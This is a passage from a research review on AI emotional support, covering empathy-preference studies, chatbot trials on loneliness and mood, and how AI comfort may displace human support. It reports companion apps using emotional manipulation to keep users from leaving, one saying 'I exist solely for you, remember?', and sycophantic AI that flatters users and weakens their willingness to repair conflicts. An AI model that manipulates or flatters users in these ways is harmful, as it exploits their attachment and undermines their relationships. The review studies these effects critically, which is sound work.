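In the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), people chose whether to receive an empathic response from a human or an AI, and then received one from the source they chose. They preferred the human, but when they chose the AI, they rated its responses more highly. They also thought the AI's responses showed more effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people value human comfort because it takes effort. However, these ratings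 came from occasions when people had chosen an AI, and Shi and colleagues found that AI comfort does best among people who choose it.

In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, about two thirds of people chose the AI. One likely reason is that the human was a stranger they would have to talk to live, whereas Wenger and colleagues mostly used human responses written in advance. A prepared response offers human sympathy with little risk of being judged by its writer. People may want to know that a human cares without having that human watch them being upset.

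All of this evidence comes from brief exchanges with strangers or from imagined situations. The sense that someone chose to care should matter more when it comes from a spouse or an old friend, whose comfort is also evidence about the future of the relationship. If these studies underestimate what AI comfort lacks, their reliance on strangers and imagined situations is probably the main reason.

### The chance to give support back

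Friends usually take turns supporting each other. Someone who complains to a friend about their manager on Monday may listen to that friend worry about money on Thursday. An AI has no troubles of its own for the user to help with, so the user stays in the role of the person who needs help.

The bar exam diaries gave weak evidence that giving support makes it easier to receive. Zhao and Epley found that people asking for help underestimate how good the helper feels, which is consistent with this. So when someone takes a problem to an AI to spare a friend, the friend may lose something too. Taking turns giving and receiving support might help explain why, in a trial described in the next section, texting a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

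De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that some users do look after their AI. In attachment theory, people under stress want comfort from someone they trust, and also want to protect and comfort others who seem distressed. De Freitas thinks companion apps bring out both because their characters seem to have problems and feelings of their own. A user who asks about the character's day and consoles it is giving support much as they would to a friend.

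This probably applies more to companion apps than to general assistants. De Freitas describes research in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their AI below all their human relationships.

If giving support is good for people partly because it makes them feel useful, looking after an AI companion could provide some of the same benefit, whether or not the companion has feelings. But looking after a companion doesn't improve a friend's life, and the companion won't remember the kindness and bring food when the user is ill. De Freitas also sees a danger in this wish to help. He describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One companion said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a sample of the general public, such tactics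 kept people talking longer.

De Freitas predicts that appeals like this will have more effect on people who are more attached to their companion. He also predicts that feelings of guilt and responsibility will help explain any displacement of human contact, beyond what users' need for comfort explains. Both predictions would test his account. He suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to care for.

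If he is right, how indebted people feel depends more on how a company designs the helper than on whether it is an AI. Someone who uses a companion app because they are afraid of burdening other people could end up staying online at midnight because they worry that leaving would hurt the app's feelings.

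## What trials of chatbots show about mood and loneliness

Most of the evidence about which drawbacks of social support AI comfort removes comes from single messages and imagined situations. Other researchers have asked people to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, or every day for weeks, and measured how they felt afterwards. How much we can learn about social support from each result depends on whether the researchers delivered comfort or only made it available, what they compared it with, how long the study lasted, what they measured and who took part. In nearly all of these studies, people had to use the chatbot, so the evidence is mainly about received support.

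Mood and loneliness can change separately, so a trial's findings can depend on which one it measures. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes loneliness as a gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. A chatbot might cheer up a new student after a bad seminar without narrowing that gap. Most of the studies below used a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes questions about feelings such as being left out. Answers about the present moment probably resemble mood more than answers about life in general do.

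### Relief straight after a conversation

In an experiment that De Freitas and colleagues ran in April 2023, participants spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
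| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell about as much with the chatbot as with a human stranger. The drop with YouTube was not statistically significant, but these tests compared each group only with its own starting level, so they don't show that the chatbot worked better than YouTube. Participants assigned to do nothing had to put away their devices and avoid people and pets, and they became lonelier, so comparing the chatbot with doing nothing can make it look more helpful than it is.

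A later experiment by De Freitas and colleagues had better comparisons. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, a formal assistant that avoided emotional replies reduced it by 2.1, and a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion had no detectable effect. Since all three groups had a chatbot to type to, most of the relief came from the companion's manner.

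Jessie's users also felt more heard, rating this at 70.6 out of 100 compared with 24.9 among the assistant's users. This gap statistically accounted for much of the difference in loneliness, which fits the idea that noticed support helps when it is responsive. But participants rated both loneliness and feeling heard after the conversation, so, as in Maisel and Gable's diary study, their mood may have affected how well understood they felt.

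A week-long experiment by the same team comes closer to showing whether the relief lasts. Every day, 314 people talked to Jessie for 15 minutes, while a control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Jessie's users had an average loneliness score of 36.6 before their conversations and 30.7 after them. Their loneliness also fell from day to day, but no faster than the control group's.

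Jessie's users don't seem to have begun later sessions less lonely than people without a chatbot, whose loneliness scores averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. The relief had apparently worn off by the next session, although there was also no clear sign that using Jessie left them lonelier the next day.

Another group only imagined the week and predicted how they would feel. They expected each conversation to reduce loneliness by 4.4 points, but the actual reduction averaged 5.9. If people underestimate how much a chatbot would help, knowing that one is available may comfort them less than it could.

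Chatbots also seem to help people calm down after an argument. In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 people vent about a bad experience in two ways, a week apart. According to Singapore Management University's *When No One's Around to Listen*, they were undergraduates describing a frustrating experience with another person. In one session they told Snapchat's My AI about it for ten minutes, and in the other they typed their thoughts into a Word document.

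Participants felt less anger, frustration and fear after venting to the chatbot than after writing, but there was no detectable difference in sadness or stress. The chatbot also did not make people feel more supported or less lonely. Hu and colleagues concluded that participants had not regarded its help as social support. That would make it a form of invisible support, which might relieve anger without the usual drawbacks of receiving support. A simpler explanation is that people judge how supported they feel by thinking of their friends and family, and ten minutes with My AI would not change those relationships.

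*Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, complicates this result. In it, 279 people vented to what they believed was either an AI or a person, but all of them received similar replies written by AI. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose by about the same amount in both groups. The two studies can both be right because the first compared the chatbot with writing, while the second compared feelings before and after venting and had no group that did not vent. Some of the improvement in the second study might also have happened if people had written in a Word document instead.

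### Two weeks with a chatbot or a fellow student

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested whether daily relief reduces loneliness over time. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a chatbot called Sam, texting another first-semester student, or writing a one-sentence journal entry.

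Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, compared with about 2 percent for both the chatbot and journaling groups. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after journaling. However, two weeks of these small daily improvements in mood did not make them less lonely.

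Kinder replies from Sam would probably not have changed this. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of the messages, which found that Sam showed more empathy and engagement than the human partners did. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than those people use now, but a better model would mostly increase an advantage Sam already had. The students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a peer, which led the researchers to suggest that people also need to give support. The researchers did not experimentally vary how much support the students gave, so this remains one explanation among several.

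One objection is that the human partners had an advantage unrelated to comfort, because a student who has made a friend has less reason to be lonely. Petrova notes that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that 37 percent of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details.

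If exchanging contact details explained the whole difference between the groups, students who did not exchange them would have improved by only 2 percent, like those who texted Sam. The 37 percent who did would then have needed an average reduction in loneliness of about 21 percent to bring the whole group to 9 percent. That is a large drop for two weeks, but not impossible for someone who has just made their first friend at university.

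The study therefore doesn't compare human and AI comfort on equal terms. This hardly matters for a university choosing between a chatbot and a texting scheme, because the chance of making a friend is one of the scheme's benefits. Fisher makes the more practical objection that the researchers arranged the relationship and required both students to show up, and few lonely people have anyone to do that for them.

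None of this affects the comparison between Sam and the journal, since neither group had a human partner. But with about 100 students in each group, that comparison could have missed a small benefit. Petrova also notes that most of the students were not severely lonely at the start, and first-year students have many chances to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggested that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

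### Longer trials of Replika and a wellbeing app

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also found no lasting effect on loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not detectably differ in loneliness or in social health, which includes feeling part of a community. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

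Replika users scored higher than people who played word games on a scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now". On day 7 they averaged 1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14, but the study detected no difference on day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the scale as a desire to connect with others, which could be a healthy effect. But someone who needed support and wasn't getting it would give the same answers.

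Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, with correlations between .61 and .71. They did not score detectably better on social health. The benefits may have been too subtle for the questionnaire, or people who feel close to a chatbot may just give it more credit.

One trial did find a small benefit for loneliness. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions either to use a wellbeing app called Flourish at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app. Their sense of belonging also grew, and they ended with more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings,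 depression, anxiety or stress.

This is almost the reverse of the result with Sam, which eased negative mood but left loneliness unchanged. The difference may come from what the chatbots encouraged people to do. Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, recommends activities such as complimenting someone and having a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect that such activities contributed to the fall in loneliness. If so, the trial supports prompting people to contact one another more than it supports AI comfort.

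The evidence from this trial is also fairly weak. The control group had no app, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting to improve. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The main benefits had p-values between .02 and .05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for even three tests. Such a correction may be too strict, because the outcomes were related and all changed in the predicted direction.

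### Emotional topics and ordinary ones

Two larger trials varied what people talked about. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Loneliness fell slightly overall, possibly because of the season. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it was better than not using it.

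People assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier, on a four-point scale, than those who could talk about anything. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Both differences are tiny and come from an analysis that adjusted for how long people talked. Because the assigned topic affected how long they talked, this adjustment could have distorted the comparison. The personal topics also involved little comfort. For example, one prompt asked for help reflecting on what the user was most grateful for.

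In text conversations, 47 percent of ChatGPT's messages were empathetic, compared with 43 percent for an expressive voice and 29 percent for a neutral one. Yet people who used text ended slightly lonelier than people who used either voice. Typing and speaking differ in many other ways, so this result doesn't show that sympathy that people notice does little good. The advantage of voice also shrank among people who talked for longer.

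*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest and most informative of these trials. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of the model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning more or less likely to act like a friend with feelings and experiences of its own. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates.

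Immediately after a conversation, the friendlier versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, friendliness had made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, the estimated effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Any effect within these intervals would be very small.

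People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06, interval −0.11 to −0.01). A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with them, people who discussed politics for a month had slightly better emotional health (0.09), while people who discussed emotional topics were about the same (0.01, interval −0.04 to 0.07). The emotional conversations therefore probably failed to help rather than did harm, but this second comparison is weaker because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly decide who had one conversation and who had a month of them.

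It's odd that arguing about government policy with a chatbot did people more good than talking to it about their feelings. Relational regulation theory could explain this, since it holds that ordinary conversation steadies people more than conversation about coping does. The emotional sessions may also have made people dwell on problems they would otherwise have left alone that day. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, and the difference is small enough that neither may matter much in practice.

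Participants' sense of being understood by the AI also fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, while their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week. Most of that rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. This suggests that losing access to a chatbot can sadden even people who did not go looking for a companion.

### A year of chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, without asking anyone to use a chatbot. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, participants answered up to four surveys, four months apart, and fewer than half completed all of them. In each survey, 26 to 30 percent reported using chatbots for social purposes,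 including advice on life decisions.

Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict lower connection.

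The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is the more secure of the two because it held with both measures. But the lack of an effect on the broader measure is not strong evidence that chatbots are harmless. Folk and Dunn describe that measure as more stable, so it may be slow to show a change that a single question detects.

It is hard to tell from this study whether chatbots cause loneliness because, as in the bar exam diaries, distressed people seek more help. Controlling for how isolated someone felt earlier solves only part of this problem. Suppose a man's closest friend is drifting away. He might start asking a chatbot for advice in spring, when he is only slightly lonely, and be much lonelier by summer. His chatbot use would then predict loneliness that it did not cause.

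Folk and Dunn could rule out some explanations of this kind. Hedrih reports that breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not greater chatbot use. An event would have to affect both to create a false link between them, so breakups are unlikely to explain the findings. A fading friendship or a slowly developing depression would not have appeared on a list of major life events. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions and warned against calling them a "spiral" because other things in people's lives could be changing.

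The same caution applies to comparing heavy and light users within a randomised trial. In the ChatGPT study, people who talked for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end, even after adjustment for their starting levels. In the week-long experiment with Jessie, people who sent more messages had slightly larger drops in loneliness after their conversations. Neither team randomly assigned how much people talked. Lonely people may have longer conversations, and people who are enjoying a conversation may send more messages, so both patterns could appear even if the amount of use had no effect.

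The randomised comparisons avoid this problem, and most of them found little or no lasting effect on loneliness in either direction. But they covered only about five to fifteen minutes of use a day, so they can't rule out harm to someone who talks to a companion for three hours every night. The experiment in which regular users gave up AI, discussed in the next section, is a better test of whether existing habits do harm.

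### How the results compare with the predictions

The table covers the main studies. For De Freitas and colleagues, it shows the week-long experiment.

| Study | Use of the chatbot | Comparison | Length | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes a day | Loneliness questions only | 7 days | 676 adults who finished | Less lonely after each session, with no sign of a growing benefit |
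| Hu and colleagues, first study | One session of venting | Writing | 10 minutes | 150 undergraduates | Less anger and fear, no gain in perceived support or loneliness |
| Hu and colleagues, second study | One session of venting | The same kind of replies, supposedly from a person | One session | 279 people | Similar improvement in both groups |
| Li and colleagues | Daily texting | Texting a peer, or a journal | 2 weeks | 296 new students | Less negative mood, loneliness no lower than with a journal |
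| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day | Word games | 3 weeks | 155 adults who finished | No detectable effect on loneliness |
| Cachia and colleagues | App access, with use twice a week | Waiting list | 6 weeks | 486 students | Slightly less lonely, no change in negative feelings |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day | Other topics and modes | 4 weeks | 981 adults | Slightly lonelier with personal topics |
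| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Other topics and degrees of friendliness | 4 weeks | 2,028 adults | Brief lift in mood, no lasting benefit from friendliness |
| Folk and Dunn | Whatever people chose | None assigned | 1 year | More than 2,000 adults | More use predicted more isolation on one of two measures |

These results fit the distinction between relief and recovery that Nils and Rimé drew from their film experiment. People felt better after talking, but the feeling mostly faded. The results also fit the weak link between received and perceived support. In Hu and colleagues' first study, a chatbot calmed people down but did not leave them feeling more supported than writing did. The differences between emotional and ordinary topics are in the direction that relational regulation theory predicts, but they are very small.

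Like the later bar exam diaries, the trials count against the idea that comforting conversations leave distress that builds up over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, even at the worst end of the confidence interval, about 20 emotional conversations over a month would have left people 0.04 standard deviations worse off than a single one, or 0.002 per conversation. The conversations could still be harmful on average for people under real strain, whom this trial did not set out to recruit.

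Friendlier versions of the AI made people feel more understood than colder versions did, by 10 points out of 100, but emotional health was the same with both, so feeling understood may not be enough to improve it. The experiment with three chatbots suggests that responsiveness may still explain the immediate relief.

The most important prediction about AI comfort, that an AI gives people the protective belief that help is available, remains untested. None of these studies had a group that was told a chatbot would be there if they needed it and then left to decide whether to use it. The Flourish trial came closest by giving students access to an app, but the students were also told to open it twice a week.

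Stress buffering is untested too. The researchers mostly recruited students and members of the public without asking whether anything was going wrong in their lives, so they could have missed even a strong buffering effect. The trials also show little about people with few others to turn to. In the experiments by Sarason and colleagues, these people gained the most from offers of help that they didn't use.

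Participants in the randomised trials talked to a chatbot because a researcher had asked them to. This differs from both asking for comfort and receiving it unasked, so the trials can't show whether asking matters. Shi and colleagues found that AI comfort works best for people who want it from an AI. People who turn to a chatbot when they are upset may benefit more than these participants did on an ordinary day, but they may also be harmed more if it responds badly.

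## How AI comfort affects support from other people

A chatbot could make someone feel better for an evening and still weaken the support they get from friends and family. The trials in the previous section mostly measured how users felt, so they provide little evidence on whether this happens.

### How AI could weaken human support

The simplest possibility is displacement, where using AI replaces contact with other people. Someone might spend an evening telling Character.AI about a bad week instead of seeing a friend. Displacement can also happen when nobody is looking for comfort. If a man asks ChatGPT how long to roast a shoulder of lamb instead of ringing his mother, he doesn't hear how she is.

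After talking to an AI, people may also feel they have discussed a problem enough and not mention it when they see their friends. This could spare everyone from going over the same details again, but it could also mean missing out on practical help, since a friend who doesn't know about a hospital appointment can't offer to drive them there.

AI could also make people seem like worse listeners by comparison. When someone complains about their manager, a friend may interrupt, forget the manager's name or partly agree with the manager. The person complaining may mind this more than they used to if they have just talked to an attentive, agreeable chatbot.

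These possibilities predict different results. Displacement should reduce the time people spend with others. If people have already talked enough about their problems, they should bring them up with others less often, even if they meet as often as before. If they judge their friends more harshly in comparison with AI, they should be less satisfied with them, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Any of these could weaken people's belief that others would help them, and that belief is more strongly linked to wellbeing than the support they actually receive.

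### Comparing people with a sycophantic AI

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of sycophantic AI on close relationships in five studies with 3,075 people. They compared an AI that affirmed users' views with one that gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. They rated the sycophantic AI 0.73 standard deviations higher for esteem support and 0.54 higher for emotional support, but no better for practical advice. People want more esteem and emotional support from someone close than from an AI.

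In another study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the AIs, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

These effects are small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic AI would expect the greater effort about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the type of AI made no difference. Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

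The study measured expectations, which may be too pessimistic. In the experiments with strangers described earlier, people found their partner less judgemental than they had feared. But someone who feels they have talked enough may never have the conversation that would correct their expectation.

The longest study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Those assigned to an AI had 12 conversations with it, often about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. That difference is equivalent to one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The study did not detect a difference in how much time the two groups spent with others.

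The study also had a group that used no AI, but its members answered questions only at the start and end, while the AI users reported their social satisfaction during the three weeks. The difference in satisfaction is therefore only between users of the two AIs. The sycophantic AI may have made friends seem disappointing, or the neutral one may have been so unrewarding to confide in that friends seemed better.

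A second step also removed any remaining validating language from the neutral AI's replies. This probably made it less warm than the assistants most people use, so the effect of switching from an ordinary chatbot to a sycophantic one could be smaller than the one measured.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction was lower because participants compared the people in their lives with the AI. Participants felt better understood by those people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. In the researchers' analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not account for the difference on its own.

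The gap used in this analysis partly measures how well people's friends understand them, and people with understanding friends are likely to be satisfied with their social lives anyway. A sycophantic AI could narrow the gap just by getting a higher rating. The narrower gap could then appear to explain lower satisfaction even if nobody had compared their friends with the AI. Comparison is still a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that satisfaction fell.

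An AI that takes the user's side in a quarrel might also damage the relationship directly. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with another 1,099 people and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. However, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in which one such conversation made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Both results can be true, because a woman may blame her brother no more than before and still decide that she doesn't owe him an apology.

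People may also start to prefer an AI as a confidant. By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change with ordinary ChatGPT, using data from the 28-day trial described in the previous section. Among people assigned to discuss personal topics, preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 percent and preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Neither preference changed much among those assigned impersonal topics.

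Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience with an AI makes people more likely to choose it next time. Their data cover only part of this process because they measure stated preferences, which may not predict whom people turn to. In that trial, discussing personal topics with ChatGPT did not make people more emotionally dependent on it, so people can prefer an AI as a confidant without needing it.

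### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can test for displacement by taking AI away. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants. One group stopped for two weeks, and the control group stopped for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

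Compared with the control group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely (−0.10 standard deviations), reported more social support (+0.10) and had more in-person contact (+0.18). Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not detectably change.

The support questionnaire was a version of the Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks how many relatives and friends a person hears from, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Because it measures both contact and the perceived availability of support, some of the increase may only reflect people being in touch with more of their friends.

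The experiment provides little evidence about AI comfort, because 84.4 percent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. The results are more relevant to whether using AI replaces asking other people for help. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. Such small exchanges could matter a good deal if relational regulation theory is right about ordinary contact.

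Requests for help that go to AI instead of other people probably explain only part of the result. When participants described how their social lives had changed, 7.7 percent mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, 18.8 percent described seeking more contact in general, and 42.3 percent noticed little or no change.

The amount of time people usually spent on AI each day made no detectable difference to how much their loneliness fell when they stopped using it. If AI only used up time that people would have spent with others, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping. They may have lost the habit of asking other people, which would matter even to someone who uses AI for only 20 minutes a day.

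Expectations could also have affected the results, because participants knew they had given up AI and some may have believed that it makes people lonely. Zhao and colleagues had the control group stop for a day partly to reduce this problem, but two weeks without AI is a much bigger change. People who expected to benefit might also have reported better moods, though, and they did not. The difference in daily social contact also grew over the two weeks, which looks more like a gradual change in habits than an immediate effect of expectations.

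At the follow-up two weeks later, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely than the control group (−0.16), and they reported using AI much less. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the two groups. Recorded use varied so much from person to person that a real reduction could have gone undetected. Participants may also have overestimated how much their AI use and their loneliness had fallen.

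The sample was also selective. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone who relies on ChatGPT during panic attacks might refuse to do, so the experiment probably missed many of the people for whom AI comfort matters most. Payment may also explain why fewer people dropped out of the two-week group (14 percent) than the control group (26 percent), since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. Correcting for this imbalance gave similar results.

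### A year with Character.AI

Companion app users are a better group for studying AI comfort, but the evidence about them is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with others in person. People who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing, after adjustment for their wellbeing a year earlier.

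The researchers multiplied these two links to estimate how much lower wellbeing might be because of reduced contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If the links are causal, using chatbots one standard deviation more intensely would lower a person's wellbeing by about 0.02 standard deviations because they would see people less. The estimates were about the same for using chatbots as companions and for telling them personal things.

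Reduced contact with other people appears to explain less than a third of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing in Zhang and colleagues' study, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for time with others, intense use still had a link of −0.06 with wellbeing, compared with −0.02 through reduced contact. The −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero.

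The causal interpretation is uncertain because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing. Suppose a woman moves to a new city between the two surveys. By the second survey, she sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to Character.AI more. Her answers would fit the displacement account, although the move caused all three changes. Adjusting for her wellbeing before the move would not solve this.

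Another problem is the loss of 63 percent of the sample, most of whom had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intense chatbot use than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for the differences they measured, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Surveys taken at a single time show similar links. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier study of 1,131 Character.AI users by members of the same team. Intense use was linked to lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. This could mean that chatbots harm isolated people, or that the most unhappy isolated people use chatbots the most.

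Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, divided 1,090 people in China into five groups by the support they got from AI. The group that got the most comfort and company from AI scored 1.76 for support received in real life, compared with 3.58 for the group that got the least support of any kind from AI. The first group also reported the least need for support. One would expect people who lack support to want more of it, so part of the difference in real-life support scores may come from how people used the rating scales.

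### Why the studies disagree about time with others

| Study | Comparison | Contact with other people | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral AI for three weeks | No detectable difference in time | Less satisfaction with social interactions after sycophantic AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | More in-person contact without AI | Less loneliness and more reported support without AI |
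| Zhang and colleagues | Heavier or lighter use of Character.AI | Less in-person time with heavier use | Lower wellbeing with heavier use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games for three weeks | No detectable effect on social interactions | More desire for contact with Replika after one and two weeks |

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues required the same number of conversations with the sycophantic AI as with the other one. If those conversations took an hour a week from people's time with friends, both groups would have lost that hour, and the difference between them would still have been zero. The study shows that sycophancy didn't change how much time people spent with others, but it doesn't show whether using an AI did.

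The trial by Guingrich and Graziano has a similar limitation, because the control group's word games also took at least ten minutes a day. A short daily task may not displace much in any case. Someone can fit in ten minutes with Replika by scrolling less on the bus, whereas a habit of several years may have replaced many small requests for support from colleagues and relatives.

The studies suggest that the amount of AI use affects how often people see others, and that the AI's manner affects how satisfied they are with other people. The first claim rests mainly on one experiment with practical users, and the second on a comparison with an unusually neutral AI. Folk and Dunn's mixed results over a year are consistent with both effects but do not establish either. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of chatbot research, likewise treats displacement as documented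 in some groups but not yet measured as a causal effect across the population.

### AI as a way back to people

An AI could also strengthen human support, for example by helping a student plan how to tell their parents they failed a year. Replika users' wish for contact is weak evidence of this, but it led to no detectable change in their relationships. The trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app that encouraged students to contact one another, provides somewhat better evidence.

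An AI can also take part in a conversation between people. *Remini* (2025) tested a chatbot that guides two people who are close through their shared memories. In a study with 48 participants, it improved their mood and sense of closeness more than a simpler chatbot that only suggested memories to discuss. People who used it also felt that their partner was more responsive. Most of the comfort here comes from the other person, so this use of AI avoids much of the competition between AI and human support. Both versions included a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the pairs would have done just as well looking through old photographs without one.

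AI might also improve the help people give. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants had three conversations with AI characters who were having difficulties and wanted to feel understood. Between conversations, some received feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short videos by a human coach, some got both, and a control group got neither. The paper concludes that such practice can make people better at communicating empathy.

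If that skill carries over to real friendships, it could reduce the harm from clumsy support. But comforting a fictional character is easier than comforting a friend who is angry with you or whose troubles you have heard about all week.

None of these studies checked whether people who had just received comfort from an AI then told a friend about the problem. Using an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation could make that conversation more likely, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic AI could persuade someone they have nothing to apologise for. Whether AI comfort leads people towards others probably depends on what the AI encourages them to do.

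### Whether AI availability could make up for the loss

Even if AI weakens human support somewhat, knowing that a chatbot is always available might compensate. In the invented buffering example from the first section, each unit of perceived support lowered a highly stressed person's distress by 5 points. Suppose a chatbot's availability adds 0.5 units to a highly stressed man's perceived support, but relying on it lowers his confidence in his friends by 0.2 units. He gains 0.3 units overall, so his distress falls by 1.5 points. If his confidence in his friends falls by 0.5 units instead, the benefit disappears.

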